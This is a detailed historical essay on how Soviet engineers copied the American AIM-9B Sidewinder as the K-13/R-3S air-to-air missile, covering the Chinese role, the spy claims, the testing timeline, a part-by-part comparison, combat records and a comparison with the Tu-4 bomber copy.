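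Two months later, for once, China had a piece of advanced technology that the Soviet Union wanted. According to the memoirs Khrushchev dictated in retirement, Moscow learned that the Chinese had an American missile and asked for it, but the Chinese delayed handing it over. The Soviets then withheld the documents for the R-12, a medium-range ballistic missile they had been preparing to share with China, and the Chinese soon handed over the Sidewinder. When Soviet engineers examined it, they found that the seeker's sensing element was missing.

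In the milder account given in histories of the Soviet design work, the Chinese handed over the missiles and parts they had collected and, after some stalling, the seeker too. In return, Moscow agreed to share what its engineers learned. The two accounts differ on whether the Soviets ever received a complete seeker, but in both, the Chinese held on to the seeker longest. It was a good part to withhold, because its detector was one of the hardest parts to copy.

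Khrushchev dictated his account after the alliance had collapsed, when it suited him to remember Mao's government as ungrateful and petty. Soviet experts went to China in November to look at the missiles, the Soviet government ordered a copy on 28 November, and parts reached the Moscow factory by the end of the year. The Chinese therefore held on to the main parts for about three months at most, although they may have kept the seeker for longer.

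China had good reasons to delay handing over the missile. Its engineers probably wanted to study it, and Moscow had just refused to help China build a modern navy, so the government had little reason to give up its only bargaining chip for nothing. Both motives are inferred from the situation, and a Chinese record of the decision would be better evidence.

The quarrel over the Sidewinder was a minor one in the Sino-Soviet split. It fell between Khrushchev and Mao's last summits, in 1958 and 1959, and an article from the Cold War International History Project argues that those summits did much to prepare the way for the break. Other disputes did far more damage. In June 1959 Moscow withdrew its promise to give China a sample atomic bomb, and in July 1960 it announced that it was recalling its experts. Khrushchev still remembered the Sidewinder affair about ten years later, probably because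 Moscow was used to deciding what to share with China and this time had to ask.

In May 1961, ten months after recalling its experts, the Soviet Union kept its side of the bargain by sending China the K-13's documents and several sample missiles.

### Did a Swedish spy supply the plans?

In his book on the Sidewinder, the sociologist Ron Westrum instead claims that the Soviet Union got the missile's plans from Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force colonel, and rushed its own version into service by 1961. He says the Soviet engineers copied the Sidewinder so closely that they duplicated the American part numbers.

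Wennerström was working for Soviet intelligence while he served as Sweden's air attaché in Washington during the 1950s. He took part in the negotiations that brought the AIM-9B to Sweden, where it became the Rb 24, and he passed information about the Sidewinder to the Soviets. Swedish police arrested him in 1963. Westrum's claim is therefore reasonable on its face, but it is unclear what Wennerström could have handed over in time to matter.

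During talks, a buyer's representative normally sees performance figures, launch limits and maintenance requirements. Production drawings usually come later, when a licence is signed and a factory needs them. Taiwan was the first foreign country to receive Sidewinders, so Sweden cannot have had its own missiles before late August 1958.

If Wennerström had delivered full plans before the autumn of 1958, Soviet behaviour that winter would be difficult to explain. Moscow pressed a touchy ally for a missile it could already have built from drawings, and it cared especially about the seeker, which would have been the most valuable part of the plans. It also had two institutes design competing seekers of their own, which would be odd if their engineers already had the original's drawings and specifications.

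If the information came in 1959, plans could have helped to finish the project but not to start it, because OKB-134 was already launching test missiles by March of that year. The first launch with a working guidance system took place only in October. Before then, a document giving the seeker's tuning, the detector's expected sensitivity or the fuse settings would have been very useful, because these are hard to work out from a captured missile.

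The part numbers do not help decide between the two routes. Manufacturers mark them on the parts themselves, so an engineer can read them from a captured missile as easily as from a drawing.

Soviet accounts of the K-13 name the Chinese missiles as the source and do not mention Wennerström. They are good evidence that the Chinese missiles were the main source, which the sequence of events also supports. They are only weak evidence that no Swedish papers reached the design bureau, because intelligence officers often pass on material without revealing where it came from, and the engineers who later wrote about the project may never have known. If any Swedish papers did reach the bureau, it was most likely in 1959, when the engineers were having trouble with the seeker.

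## How did Soviet engineers get from captured parts to a missile in production?

The project began in China in November 1958, when the Soviet government sent 31 specialists from 17 organisations, apparently under Ivan Toropov, to examine the 2.8-metre American missiles that the Chinese had collected. Soviet design bureaus relied on outside institutes and plants for seekers, fuses and propellant, so each supplier had reason to send someone to see the part it might soon have to make.

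### The order to copy

On 28 November the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, ordered industry to copy the Sidewinder and produce it at Plant 134 in Tushino, a district of Moscow. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* dates the decision to 13 October. The November date is better supported, because the decree of that day has a known number, 1313-631, and because the specialists had not yet gone to China in October. They travelled under an earlier government decision, which the ministers could well have made on 13 October, nineteen days after the battle.

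Another Moscow bureau, OKB-4 under M. R. Bisnovat, was first given the job of designing the copy. Its engineers were already busy with their own missile, the R-8, so the work passed to OKB-134, where Toropov and B. V. Zhuravlyov led it. According to Hpasp, which doesn't mention Bisnovat, the order of 28 November went straight to Toropov's bureau. Both accounts could be true if Bisnovat had already declined by then, as Toropov's trip to China suggests.

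The order forced OKB-134 to suspend work on its own missile, the K-7. The government had evidently decided that a copy would be ready sooner than a Soviet design. Toropov's engineers saw why when they compared the Sidewinder with their own experimental missiles, which were larger, more complicated and much less reliable.

Much of what is known about these months probably goes back to the same two Russian historians, V. Markovskiy and K. Perov. missilery.info lists an article of theirs among its sources, and Hpasp's footnotes cite a Russian book with almost the same title. Both accounts also repeat the impossible date of early 1958 for the arrival of a first Sidewinder, though their claim that it had fallen into a muddy rice field is believable. When the two agree on a detail, it is safer to count them as one source.

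### Sorting two thousand pieces

About 2,000 pieces reached Plant 134 at the end of 1958, some in good condition and some badly damaged. The engineers had relatively little trouble with the mechanical parts. Hpasp counts only 20 moving parts in the whole missile, slightly fewer than the American counts. The electronics were harder because the Americans had packed them into a compartment 45 cm long and set them in solid plastic.

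To cut the electronics out of the hard plastic around them, the plant brought in master carvers from Yakutia, a region of Siberia known for carving bone and mammoth ivory. In another version of the story, the Chinese had wrapped the parts in plastic for the journey and the carvers only sorted them. Hpasp's version makes more sense, because the plastic protected the electronics against the shock of launch, and unwrapping parts would not have required carvers. Cutting a glass tube and its hair-thin wires out of a hard block without breaking them was close to their usual work.

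The missile's construction made the sorting easier. The finished Soviet missile had five compartments that mechanics could separate and replace:

1. the homing head
2. the steering section, with the gas generator and the fuse for direct hits
3. the warhead
4. the proximity fuse
5. the rocket motor

If engineers could tell which compartment a fragment came from, they knew roughly what it did and which institute should examine it. They still had to adjust the homing head and steering section together after assembly, so the groups responsible for those parts could not work entirely independently.

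The engineers then measured the parts and drew them. Each drawing had to give the part's dimensions, converted from inches to millimetres, as well as its material, surface finish and tolerance, which is how far a part may depart from its stated size and still be acceptable. The outside measurements, at least, were accurate. The Soviet missile had exactly the same diameter as the American one, and ground crews could hang it on the launchers used on American aircraft.

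### What several broken missiles can show

A single intact Sidewinder would have shown how everything fitted together. The most obvious advantage of having several damaged ones was that a part crushed in one missile might have survived in another. Suppose a missile has 500 different parts, and half of those in any wreck are good enough to measure. With one wreck, engineers would have to guess at 250 parts. With three, the chance that a given part is ruined in all of them is one in eight, so they would have to guess at only about 62.

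Real damage is less random than this. A falling missile usually lands nose first, so the seeker tends to be the most damaged part. That may be another reason Moscow pressed the Chinese so hard for the seeker. The missile that lodged in the MiG and the one from the rice field were probably more valuable than two typical wrecks, because both landed fairly softly.

Engineers with spare samples can also destroy some for testing. They have to dissolve a piece of an alloy to find out what it contains, and they often have to saw through a joint to find out how it was made. If they have only one missile, every such test uses up something they can't replace.

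Comparing samples also gives some idea of the tolerances. If a shaft measures 6.35 mm in one missile, an engineer cannot tell whether the American drawing allowed an error of a hundredth of a millimetre or a tenth. If three shafts agree to within a hundredth while the holes in three brackets differ by half a millimetre, he knows that the shaft needs the more precise machine. Three samples give only a rough answer, however. When sizes follow a bell curve, the largest and smallest of three parts differ on average by about 1.7 standard deviations, whereas nearly all the factory's parts fall within a range of six standard deviations. A copier who took the difference he measured as the limit would make his parts far more precisely, and expensively, than the Americans did.

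Spare samples also help engineers tell a missile's faults from its design. The Sidewinder lodged in the MiG had failed to explode, so engineers copying only that missile could have reproduced whatever was wrong with it.

More wrecks would not have helped with the fuel, because Taiwanese pilots had fired every one of these missiles. The rocket motors had burned out before they reached the ground, and the gas generators very probably had too. The engineers were left with empty cases, nozzles and soot, which must have made it harder to match the American propellant.

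### Firing without guidance

The first launches took place in March 1959, less than four months after the order, when a modified MiG-19 fighter, the SM-9/3T, fired two missiles. According to a photo caption on the Russian aviation site aviadejavu.ru, the first flight tests were also in 1959 on a MiG-19 of this type, though the caption uses the name R-13, which belongs to a 1970s version of the missile.

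Pilots then fired twelve missiles without guidance, in what the engineers called ballistic mode. Such shots can show whether a missile leaves its rail cleanly, its motor burns properly and its rollerons keep it from spinning. They also let the bureau begin flight tests without waiting for either of the two rival seekers.

The spring test launches went poorly. In one series of three, the self-destruct mechanism, which should blow up a missile that has missed, did not work. Five launches at ground targets were also unsatisfactory, although the service version could later attack parked aircraft with their engines running, locomotives and boats. The first launch with a working guidance system came only in October, so the missiles that missed in the spring either had no seeker or had one that did not yet work. The bureau spent the summer improving the design.

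### The attempt to cancel the project

That summer some officials tried to stop the project, arguing that the Sidewinder had done badly over the Taiwan Strait and was not worth copying. Dmitry Ustinov, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers, replied that the Taiwanese pilots' inexperience was to blame, not the missile. According to Hpasp, the Soviet air force knew of only five launches during the crisis.

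According to the Taiwanese figures, four of the six missiles fired on 24 September hit, a better rate than American pilots later managed over Vietnam. By that count, both the critics and Ustinov were wrong. The critics probably had to judge from what the Chinese told them and from the parts at Plant 134. A Sidewinder that worked destroyed itself when it exploded, so China could recover only the ones that had failed. Someone who believed that there had been five launches, and who knew of parts from three missiles as well as the one in the MiG, would have concluded that at most one shot had succeeded.

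Ustinov's side won, probably before the end of August. On 22 August 1959, before any Soviet copy had homed on a target, the party leadership and the Council of Ministers issued a further decree that raised the requirements. According to missilery.info, the new version had to work at launch ranges of 0.4 to 7.6 km and at altitudes of up to 21.5 km.

### From a parachute to a pilotless jet

On 21 October 1959 a pilot fired the first K-13 with working guidance, at a target descending by parachute. Such a target hardly moves across the seeker's view, so this was about the easiest test of homing in the air. The bureau intended the missile for a new version of the MiG-21, but the prototype, the E-7, was not ready, so the engineers used an SM-12, a development of the MiG-19.

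The next target was a MiG-15M, an old fighter converted to fly by remote control. Two aircraft, the SM-12/3T and the SM-12/4T, fired two missiles with measuring instruments and one live missile at it. An instrumented missile is more useful than a live one at this stage because it records how the seeker and fins behave. The K-13 shot down its first pilotless MiG-15 on 8 December.

Four days later the state trials began, the formal tests a Soviet weapon had to pass before the government would approve it. A MiG-21 prototype, the E-6T/2, joined the two SM-12s. The three aircraft destroyed five MiG-15Ms, two of which were shot down by the E-6T/2. The number of missiles fired is not known, so the success rate can't be calculated.

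These first firings at aircraft took place in conditions similar to those of the battle near Wenzhou Bay. The pilots launched at heights of 11.8 to 13 km, from 1.7 to 2.6 km away, and a remotely controlled MiG-15 is unlikely to have made sharp turns. The trials showed that the K-13 could do what the Sidewinder had already done, but they gave little evidence of how it would perform at low altitude against a pilot who knew an enemy was behind him.

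### The production order and the K-13A

On 2 February 1960, just over seven weeks after the state trials began, the Council of Ministers ordered series production at Plant 43 in Moscow and Plant 485 in Kiev. Although missilery.info describes this as mass production, the factories seem to have built only a modest number of missiles, according to valka.cz. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* calls the first version transitional.

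The main reason was that the first K-13's range fell short of what the government wanted. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* gives a range of about 3.5 km for the first K-13 and 7 km for the K-13A, and attributes the increase to a better rocket engine that ran for 21 seconds instead of 11. This must be a mix-up, because the same article gives the engine's burn time as about three seconds at most. The gas generator was the part that ran longer.

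Arithmetic shows that the gas supply limited the first K-13's range. The official range of 7.6 km applies when the fighter and its target fly at the same speed, so the missile has to gain 7.6 km on the target before its gas runs out. To do that in 21 seconds, it must fly an average of about 360 metres per second faster than the target. At that average, a missile with 11 seconds of gas gains about 4 km, which is close to the figure for the first K-13. The motor gave that missile enough speed to go further, but after 11 seconds it could no longer steer.

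Sources disagree on whether the longer-burning generator improved on the American missile or only matched it. According to Hpasp, the AIM-9B had 20 seconds of gas, in which case the first K-13 had about half the original's steering time and the K-13A restored it. In other accounts, the AIM-9B had 11 seconds, like the first K-13, and the Soviet engineers chose a longer time partly because it made the missile easier to manufacture.

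Tests of the K-13A began early in 1960. In some flights the pilots tracked crewed aircraft, including MiG-19s, Il-28 and Tu-16 bombers and the newest Soviet fighters, which presumably showed how well the seeker picked up different engines. For launches, the targets were pilotless MiG-17s and Il-28s. In August the air force's research institute recommended adopting the missile with the MiG-21, but the work then fell behind schedule. By June 1961 the testers had launched 32 missiles and shot down five MiG-17s and one Il-28. Some of the 32 were probably instrumented missiles without warheads, so six out of 32 is likely to understate how often the K-13A came close enough to destroy a target.

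Factory 21 in Gorky finished the first batch of MiG-21F-13 fighters in July 1960, with half the previous gun armament to make room for two K-13s. The government accepted the aircraft on 27 October 1960, but did not settle the official characteristics of its main weapon until 2 March 1962, in the decision that also accepted the next model, the MiG-21PF. The K-13A then became the R-3S, where the S indicated that the missile guided itself.

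The extra range, which took most of these two years to develop, mattered little in the missile's first big war. missilery.info reports that the great majority of R-3S launches over Vietnam took place at 1.2 to 2.5 km, and only five percent at more than 2.5 km. The first K-13 would have had enough range for nearly all of them. The requirement for more range made more sense against bombers flying high and straight, which the MiG-21PF interceptor had to stop.

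### Which date counts as the finish?

Writers who want to know how long the copy took can choose from several milestones, and each of them is a real event.

| Milestone | Date | Time since the battle | What was still lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launches from an aircraft | March 1959 | 6 months | Working guidance |
| First guided launch | 21 October 1959 | 13 months | A hit on an aircraft |
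| First pilotless jet shot down | 8 December 1959 | 14 months | State trials |
| Production order | 2 February 1960 | 16 months | The range the government wanted |
| MiG-21F-13 accepted | 27 October 1960 | 25 months | Agreed characteristics for its missile |
| R-3S accepted | 2 March 1962 | 41 months | – |

*R-3, R-13M guided missile* dates the missile's entry into service to 1960, and Westrum has it in service by 1961. Both dates are defensible, because Soviet units could use a missile before the paperwork was complete. Poland received its first MiG-21F-13, with missiles, on 29 September 1961, five months before the Soviet government formally accepted the R-3S. The production order, fourteen months after the decree, is the fairest end point for measuring how quickly Soviet engineers could turn captured parts into a working missile. The Soviet air force did not have the weapon it had asked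 for until March 1962.

By then other countries were already preparing to build the missile. On 29 August 1960 the Soviet Union agreed to let Czechoslovakia make it under licence, and in July 1961 six Soviet specialists arrived to judge whether Czechoslovak factories could do so. The planners expected to need between 4,100 and 4,300 workers to make 4,000 missiles a year. A design office in Trenčín adapted the Soviet production documents for local use. When the Czechoslovaks tested their first missiles over the Kazakh steppe, every one missed. They found and corrected the faults, and a second round of tests went well.

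## How faithful was the copy?

The R-3S, the version that the Soviet air force adopted in 1962, matched the AIM-9B Sidewinder in shape, size and steering method, but its rocket fuel and seeker were Soviet designs. How faithful a copy it was depends largely on which parts are compared.

### The two missiles side by side

The table marks each part as a direct copy, a functional substitute or a deliberate change by Soviet engineers. Most of the American figures come from *Raytheon (Philco/General Electric) AAM-N-7/GAR-8/AIM-9 Sidewinder*, a reference page whose author warns that sources differ slightly. Most of the Soviet figures come from missilery.info, which lists a 2005 textbook on the R-3S among its sources. Apart from the power supply, the first K-13 probably had much the same parts.

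| Part | AIM-9B | K-13 and R-3S | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | 2.83 m long, 127 mm across, 70 kg | 2.84 m long, 127 mm across, 75.3 kg | Direct copy |
| Fins | Span 0.56 m | Span 0.53 m | Direct copy, slightly smaller |
| Rollerons | Air-driven wheels on the tail fins | The same | Direct copy |
| Steering | Gas pressure sets the torque on each fin | The same | Direct copy |
| Power supply | Gas generator, 20 s | Gas generator, 11 s in the K-13 and at least 21 s in the R-3S | Functional substitute, changed for the R-3S |
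| Seeker | Uncooled lead sulphide, 4° field of view, follows a target up to 25° off the missile's axis | Uncooled lead sulphide, 3.5° field of view, also 25° | Functional substitute |
| Fuse | Infrared proximity fuse and contact fuse | The same two types | Probably a direct copy |
| Warhead | 4.5 kg, effective to about 9 m | 11.3 kg, effective to 10–11 m | Change |
| Motor | 17.8 kN for 2.2 s | 10–25 kN for 1.7–3.2 s | Functional substitute |
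| Launch range | 1.8 km at sea level, 10.6 km at an altitude of 15 km | K-13 about 3.5 km; R-3S about 2 km low down, up to 7.6 km high up | – |

The steering is the clearest case of direct copying, because the Soviet engineers took the idea as well as the shape. According to missilery.info's description of the steering compartment, *Рулевой отсек УР Р-3С*, two pistons pushed against each other on each pair of fins. A signal from the seeker made the gas pressure higher behind one piston than the other. This difference set the torque on the fins, as in McLean's design.

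The fuse is harder to classify. missilery.info's *Non-contact optical fuse R-3S* describes eight small infrared receivers around the body, four pointing forward at 45 degrees to the missile's axis and four at 75 degrees. As the missile overtook a jet, the hot exhaust crossed the view of the 45-degree receivers and then that of the 75-degree receivers. To reduce false alarms, the fuse set off the warhead only if both signals came in that order within a tenth of a second. For a jet 9 metres to the side and a closing speed of 150 metres per second, the slowest the fuse allowed for, the gap between signals works out at about 0.04 seconds. An engineer could measure the angles on a captured fuse, so the layout may well be American, though the detectors inside must have been Soviet.

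The warhead appears to have changed most, from 4.5 kg in the American missile to 11.3 kg in the Soviet one, but the two weights may not measure the same thing. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* explains that Soviet tests showed the American warhead to be too small. The R-3S warhead was a cylinder 350 mm long and 127 mm across, with a volume of about 4.4 litres. If the American warhead was about the same size, a weight of 4.5 kg would make it about as dense as water, and both explosive and metal casing are much denser than that. The 4.5 kg is more likely to be the explosive alone. missilery.info lists a second, unexplained weight of 5.2 kg for the Soviet warhead. This is probably its explosive, which would make the Soviet charge only about 15 percent heavier. The warhead's effective radius also grew by only a metre or two.

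### What the weaker propellant cost

According to histories of the project, Soviet industry could not make the Sidewinder's propellant in the late 1950s, so the engineers had to use a weaker one. missilery.info describes the replacement as a 1.57-metre tube of solid fuel with a star-shaped channel through the middle. The fuel burned outwards from the channel, which kept the pressure fairly constant and protected the aluminium casing from the heat.

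A weaker fuel gives less push per kilogram, so a designer has to burn more of it to get the same push. The Soviet engineers seem to have done this. The R-3S motor's total impulse, which is its thrust multiplied by its burn time, was at least 38,100 newton-seconds. Kopp's figure for the AIM-9B comes to about 36,500, and the thrust and burn time in the table give about 39,200, so the two motors delivered practically the same total push. The extra fuel added weight, and Hpasp lists a heavier motor among the differences from the Sidewinder.

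The extra weight made the missile slightly slower. The calculation that gave the AIM-9B a speed gain of about 520 metres per second with Kopp's impulse, or 560 with the higher impulse, gives the R-3S about 505. The R-3S therefore gained 3 to 10 percent less speed, partly because of its warhead.

The Soviet fuel also burned more slowly in the cold. The motor took 3.2 seconds to burn out at −54 °C, compared with 1.7 seconds at 60 °C. The fuse became ready only 0.1 to 0.8 seconds after burnout, so a cold missile flew farther before it could work. If it took 3.2 seconds to gain 500 metres per second, it would have been about 800 metres ahead of the fighter at burnout and up to 1,200 metres ahead when its fuse was ready. A warm missile would have been roughly 475 to 825 metres ahead when its fuse was ready. Published minimum launch ranges are 1.2 km at high altitude, where missiles get cold, and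 0.7 km at low altitude, so the fuel's temperature probably explains part of the difference. However, all solid fuel burns more slowly in the cold, so the American motor must have had some of the same trouble.

The missile's exhaust could also disturb the launching fighter's engine, even though the fuel contained a potassium salt to reduce the exhaust's effect on the aircraft. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* mentions that Polish MiG-23s did not carry the R-3S under the fuselage for this reason.

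### The Soviet seeker

The engineers had the most trouble with the seeker. They could see how the American one worked, but they could not tell how to make its lead sulphide detector by examining a specimen. The government had not asked for a copy of every detail, so two institutes, NII-10 and NII-569, each designed a seeker based on the American one, and the better design was to go into the missile. The TGS-13, designed by D. M. Khorol's team at NII-569, beat NII-10's IGS-59.

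Much of the TGS-13 resembles the Sidewinder's seeker. missilery.info's *Thermal homing head of UR R-3C* describes the same arrangement of mirrors, patterned disc, spinning magnet and coils. The magnet turned about 72 times a second, compared with 70 in the AIM-9B. The amplifier had one filter tuned to 800 cycles a second, for the flicker, and another tuned to 66, for the disc's rotation, so the disc produced about twelve flickers per turn. A germanium filter in front of the detector blocked wavelengths shorter than 1.8 micrometres, including all visible light, and the detector was most sensitive at 2.4 to 2.5 micrometres.

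On paper the Soviet seeker, the TGS-13, was nearly as good as the American one. Its field of view was slightly narrower, and it could turn just as far to follow a target. The sun had to be at least 20 degrees away. The clearest sign that something was lost in copying is its detection range. It could detect an Il-28, a twin-engined jet bomber, from at most 7.6 km, and it reached that distance only from directly behind and at altitudes above 15 km. The R-3S's official maximum range is also 7.6 km. The AIM-9B's maximum at that altitude was 10.6 km, with practically the same steering time. The Soviet seeker may therefore have limited the R-3S's range at high altitude. But the American figure may only describe how far the missile could fly, whether or not its seeker could detect a bomber at that distance.

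Few pilots needed those 3 km, since nearly all R-3S launches over Vietnam took place at short range. The delay caused by the seeker was a bigger problem, as the first guided launch came seven months after the first test launches.

### Eleven seconds or twenty-two?

According to many popular accounts, the R-3S's seeker took 22 seconds to start up or settle, compared with 11 seconds for the first K-13. Several cite an old Federation of American Scientists web page. If true, this would be a serious fault, because a pilot with an enemy in front of him could hardly wait 22 seconds.

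The figures almost certainly describe how long the missile could steer. The gas generator's charge burned for at least 21 seconds in the R-3S, and when it ran out the missile lost its steering and its electricity together. Other parts of the missile have matching times:

- The seeker's gyroscope spun freely after launch, because the coils that drove it took their power from the aircraft. Its specification required at least 50 turns a second after 21 seconds, down from about 72. (The English translation has the 21 seconds starting when the power comes on, but a gyroscope with its power on would not slow down.)
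- The fuse destroyed a missile that had missed 21 to 23 seconds after launch.
- The tracer in the tail, which let the pilot follow the missile by eye, burned for at least 23 seconds.

A slow start would also have made no difference to the pilot. The aircraft powered the seeker from before take-off and could keep it running for two hours. The missile began to steer less than a second after it left its rail. If the seeker had needed 22 seconds after launch, most missiles that missed would have blown up before they began to home. The 22-second claim probably began as a misreading of the power supply's running time.

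The range of 10.6 km also favours Hpasp's figure of 20 seconds for the AIM-9B's steering time over the 11 seconds in other accounts. At a height of 15 km, the missile flew at most about 500 metres per second faster than the fighter, so it would have gained no more than 5.5 km in 11 seconds on a target flying at the fighter's speed, and about 10 km in 20 seconds. The K-13A's longer steering time therefore only matched the American missile's.

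The most likely reason the first K-13 fell short is its gas generator's fuel, since the engineers had no unburned American sample. missilery.info's *Gas generator of R-3S rocket* describes four 3 mm holes in the front of the later charge, which made it reach full pressure quickly. Electric heaters warmed the charge before launch.

### Interchangeable parts and copied part numbers

Two stories are often told as proof that the copy was exact. In one, mechanics could swap parts between the American and Soviet missiles and still have a working weapon. In the other, Soviet engineers copied even the American part numbers.

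Popular accounts say that NATO forces examined captured Atolls and found that Atoll and Sidewinder parts worked in either missile. They take this story from the Sidewinder Room at the US Naval Museum of Armament and Technology, at China Lake. The accounts don't say who tried this, when, or with which parts, and "worked" could mean anything from moving the fins on a test bench to hitting a target.

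The story that parts could be swapped between the two missiles is easy to believe for some of the parts, since both missiles fitted the same launchers. Israel captured some K-13s in Sinai in 1967 and used them on its French-built Mirage fighters, though apparently without shooting anything down. A warhead or motor needs little more than a matching joint and a few electrical contacts to connect to the rest of the missile, so these sections could have been interchangeable if the engineers copied the joints exactly.

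Interchangeability is much less believable for the seeker. Mechanics had to adjust each seeker together with its steering compartment, so they could not freely swap seekers even between two Soviet missiles. An American seeker on a Soviet steering section would have had to produce signals of the right strength for electronics that a different team had designed. It might have moved the fins in the right direction, but the missile would probably have steered badly.

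The claim about copied part numbers goes back to Westrum's book, which tells the story of the Sidewinder from China Lake's side. The Soviet names for the main assemblies count against taking it literally. The seeker was the 451-K, the proximity fuse the 454-K, the turbine generator the BP-13V3 and the motor the PRD-80A, so OKB-134 and its suppliers had their own numbering. Some small parts could still have carried American numbers. A draughtsman copying a bracket with a number stamped into the metal might have included the number because nobody had told him to leave it out. A photograph of a Soviet part with an American number on it would confirm that this happened.

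Both stories come from the place where the missile was invented, and they may be two versions of one story. They fit the mechanical parts well enough, but neither is good evidence about the seeker or the fuel, for which the Soviet engineers had to find their own solutions.

### How the two missiles did in combat

A copy can look right and still perform badly, so the combat record is a natural test of the K-13. The figures below are claims by the side that fired the missiles, and pilots in most air wars have claimed more victories than they won.

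| Where and when | Missile | Launches | Kills claimed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Strait, 24 September 1958 | AIM-9B | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Vietnam, US Air Force, 1965–68 | AIM-9B | 175 | 28 | 16% |
| Vietnam, North Vietnamese air force, 1966 | R-3S | 46 | 16 | 35% |
| Egypt, 3 November 1968 | R-3S | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| India, 1965 and 1971 | R-3S | At least 14 | 1 or 2 | At most 14% |
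| Iraq, 1980–83 | R-3S | About 200 | Very few | Close to zero |

The most surprising figure is North Vietnam's 35 percent, which would make the copy twice as successful as the original in the same war. According to missilery.info, the 16 kills were among 57 American aircraft that North Vietnamese fighters shot down in 1966. If the R-3S had done only as well as the AIM-9B, 46 launches would have produced about seven kills, so more than half of the 16 claimed kills would have to be false.

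North Vietnamese pilots often fired their missiles in volleys and then left at high speed, which makes the figure even harder to accept. If they always fired two at a time, 46 missiles would make 23 attacks, and 16 kills would mean that about 70 percent of the attacks succeeded. Each missile would then have needed about a 45 percent chance of hitting by itself, three times the AIM-9B's rate. Good attacking positions might explain some of the difference, but overclaiming probably explains some too.

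The American figure is also uncertain, but less so. Hpasp attributes the 28 kills to Phantoms flying between 1965 and 1968, while *Raytheon (Philco/General Electric) AAM-N-7/GAR-8/AIM-9 Sidewinder* divides the same number between the AIM-9B and the AIM-9E, an improved version with a cooled seeker. If the AIM-9E made some of the kills, the AIM-9B's rate was slightly different.

The sources conflict most over India's results with the missile. India first used the R-3S in combat in September 1965, when Wing Commander Wollen, leading a pair of MiG-21s, fired two and hit nothing. For the war of December 1971, missilery.info credits Indian MiG-21s with ten victories, eight with guns and two with the R-3S. Another account lists one certain missile victory across both wars, an F-104 Starfighter, and three Pakistani aircraft damaged. The accounts may differ over whether one of the damaged aircraft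 later crashed, but either way, guns scored most of the victories.

Iraq's record, which looks disastrous, is the least informative. According to an account of the war from the Iraqi side, Iranian aircraft mostly flew less than 30 metres above the ground, where a 1950s heat-seeking missile had to distinguish an engine from warm desert. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* gives 1,000 metres as the lowest height at which pilots could use the R-3S. The same account describes few air battles, which is hard to reconcile with 200 launches, so the launch figure may also be wrong.

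### The missile, the pilots or the conditions?

Each missile's success rate varied more from war to war than it differed from the other missile's. The AIM-9B's ranged from 67 percent over the Taiwan Strait to 16 percent over Vietnam, and the R-3S's from 35 percent to almost nothing. The missiles had hardly changed between those wars, so the quality of the copy can't be the main reason for the differences.

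Firing position was probably the most important factor. The R-3S and the AIM-9B had the same basic limits. Taiwanese pilots in 1958 and North Vietnamese pilots in 1966 could often stay within these limits because they approached from behind and fired at aircraft flying fairly straight. American Phantom crews more often met MiGs turning hard at low altitude. Iraqi pilots were used to turning at up to 8 g in their MiG-21s, and many preferred their guns to a missile they could fire only in a gentle turn.

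How often a pilot got into a good firing position, and whether he noticed when he was not in one, depended on his training. On 3 November 1968, Egyptian pilots fired 13 missiles to shoot down two Israeli Mirages. missilery.info attributes this to abrupt manoeuvres by Arab pilots who ignored the launch limits. It also reports that North Vietnamese MiG-21s shot down 50 aircraft in 53 air battles in 1967, which it attributes to better skills and closer attention to the tactical advice. The source is Russian and had some reason to blame foreign pilots for a Soviet missile's failures, but its explanation fits the known limits of the R-3S.

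Judging the copying itself requires cases in which a pilot did everything right and the missile still failed, and there are a few. An Indian MiG-21 intercepted a Pakistani Sabre, but both its K-13s failed to fire, a fault attributed in one account to the wiring of the export version. Some writers describe the R-3S as unreliable even when fired from a good position, while missilery.info describes it as dependable and undemanding. The AIM-9B also had unreliable electronics, and no published test seems to have compared the two missiles under the same conditions.

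The war of December 1971 came closest to such a test, because both missiles were used in it. Pakistan claimed six certain kills with the AIM-9B, and India claimed one or two with the R-3S. The success rates can't be compared without the number of Pakistani launches, and the two air forces flew different fighters. Indian missiles also damaged three Pakistani aircraft without destroying them, which suggests that the R-3S lacked explosive power. The website missilery.info lists this among the missile's faults, though published weights make its warhead two and a half times as heavy as the American one. The complaint makes more sense if the two warheads were closer in size than those weights suggest.

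## Was the K-13 copied faster than a bomber or a jet engine, and why?

Soviet industry had copied complicated foreign machines before the Sidewinder. In the 1940s it copied the American B-29 bomber as the Tu-4 and made its own versions of two British jet engines, the Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent. The K-13 reached its first full test in about half the time the Tu-4 needed, but it had lost much of that lead by the time it entered regular service. The engines probably took less time to copy than the K-13.

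Popular accounts give about two years for both the missile and the bomber, but they measure to different stages. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* has the K-13 in service within two years, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) has Soviet industry producing flyable B-29s in "two short years", which runs only to the first flight. A fair comparison has to start each project at the order to copy and look at the same stages.

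### The bomber

On 29 July 1944 a B-29 called Ramp Tramp, damaged in a raid on Manchuria, landed at Vladivostok. Three more followed, one of which crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and later staged their escape through Iran. It kept the bombers, having earlier asked the United States for 120 B-29s and been ignored.

Andrei Tupolev, who designed large aircraft, was already working on his own bomber, the 64, but it was late and lacked essential navigation and bombing equipment. In June 1945 Stalin ordered him to copy the B-29 instead, within two years. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the project had the highest priority, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, controlled it directly. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* describes people in Moscow watching Ramp Tramp come in to land one day that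 June with red stars on its wings.

Tupolev's engineers took one of the bombers apart, kept another whole for reference, flew a third, Ramp Tramp, to collect data and train crews, and stripped the wreck for parts. They measured, photographed and weighed each piece and analysed its material. CBS News reports that the work involved about 105,000 parts, 40,000 drawings and 900 factories and research institutes, with people working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Other accounts give 105,000 as the number of drawings, so someone has probably confused the two figures.

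The drawings reached the aircraft plant in Kazan in April 1946, according to Nuclear Companion, a website on nuclear weapons and the aircraft that carried them. Finishing 40,000 drawings in ten months meant about 130 a day. Kazan completed the first Tu-4 on 28 February 1947, and it flew on 19 May, a month before the deadline. A passenger version, the Tu-70, had flown six months earlier, reportedly with some parts from the American aircraft.

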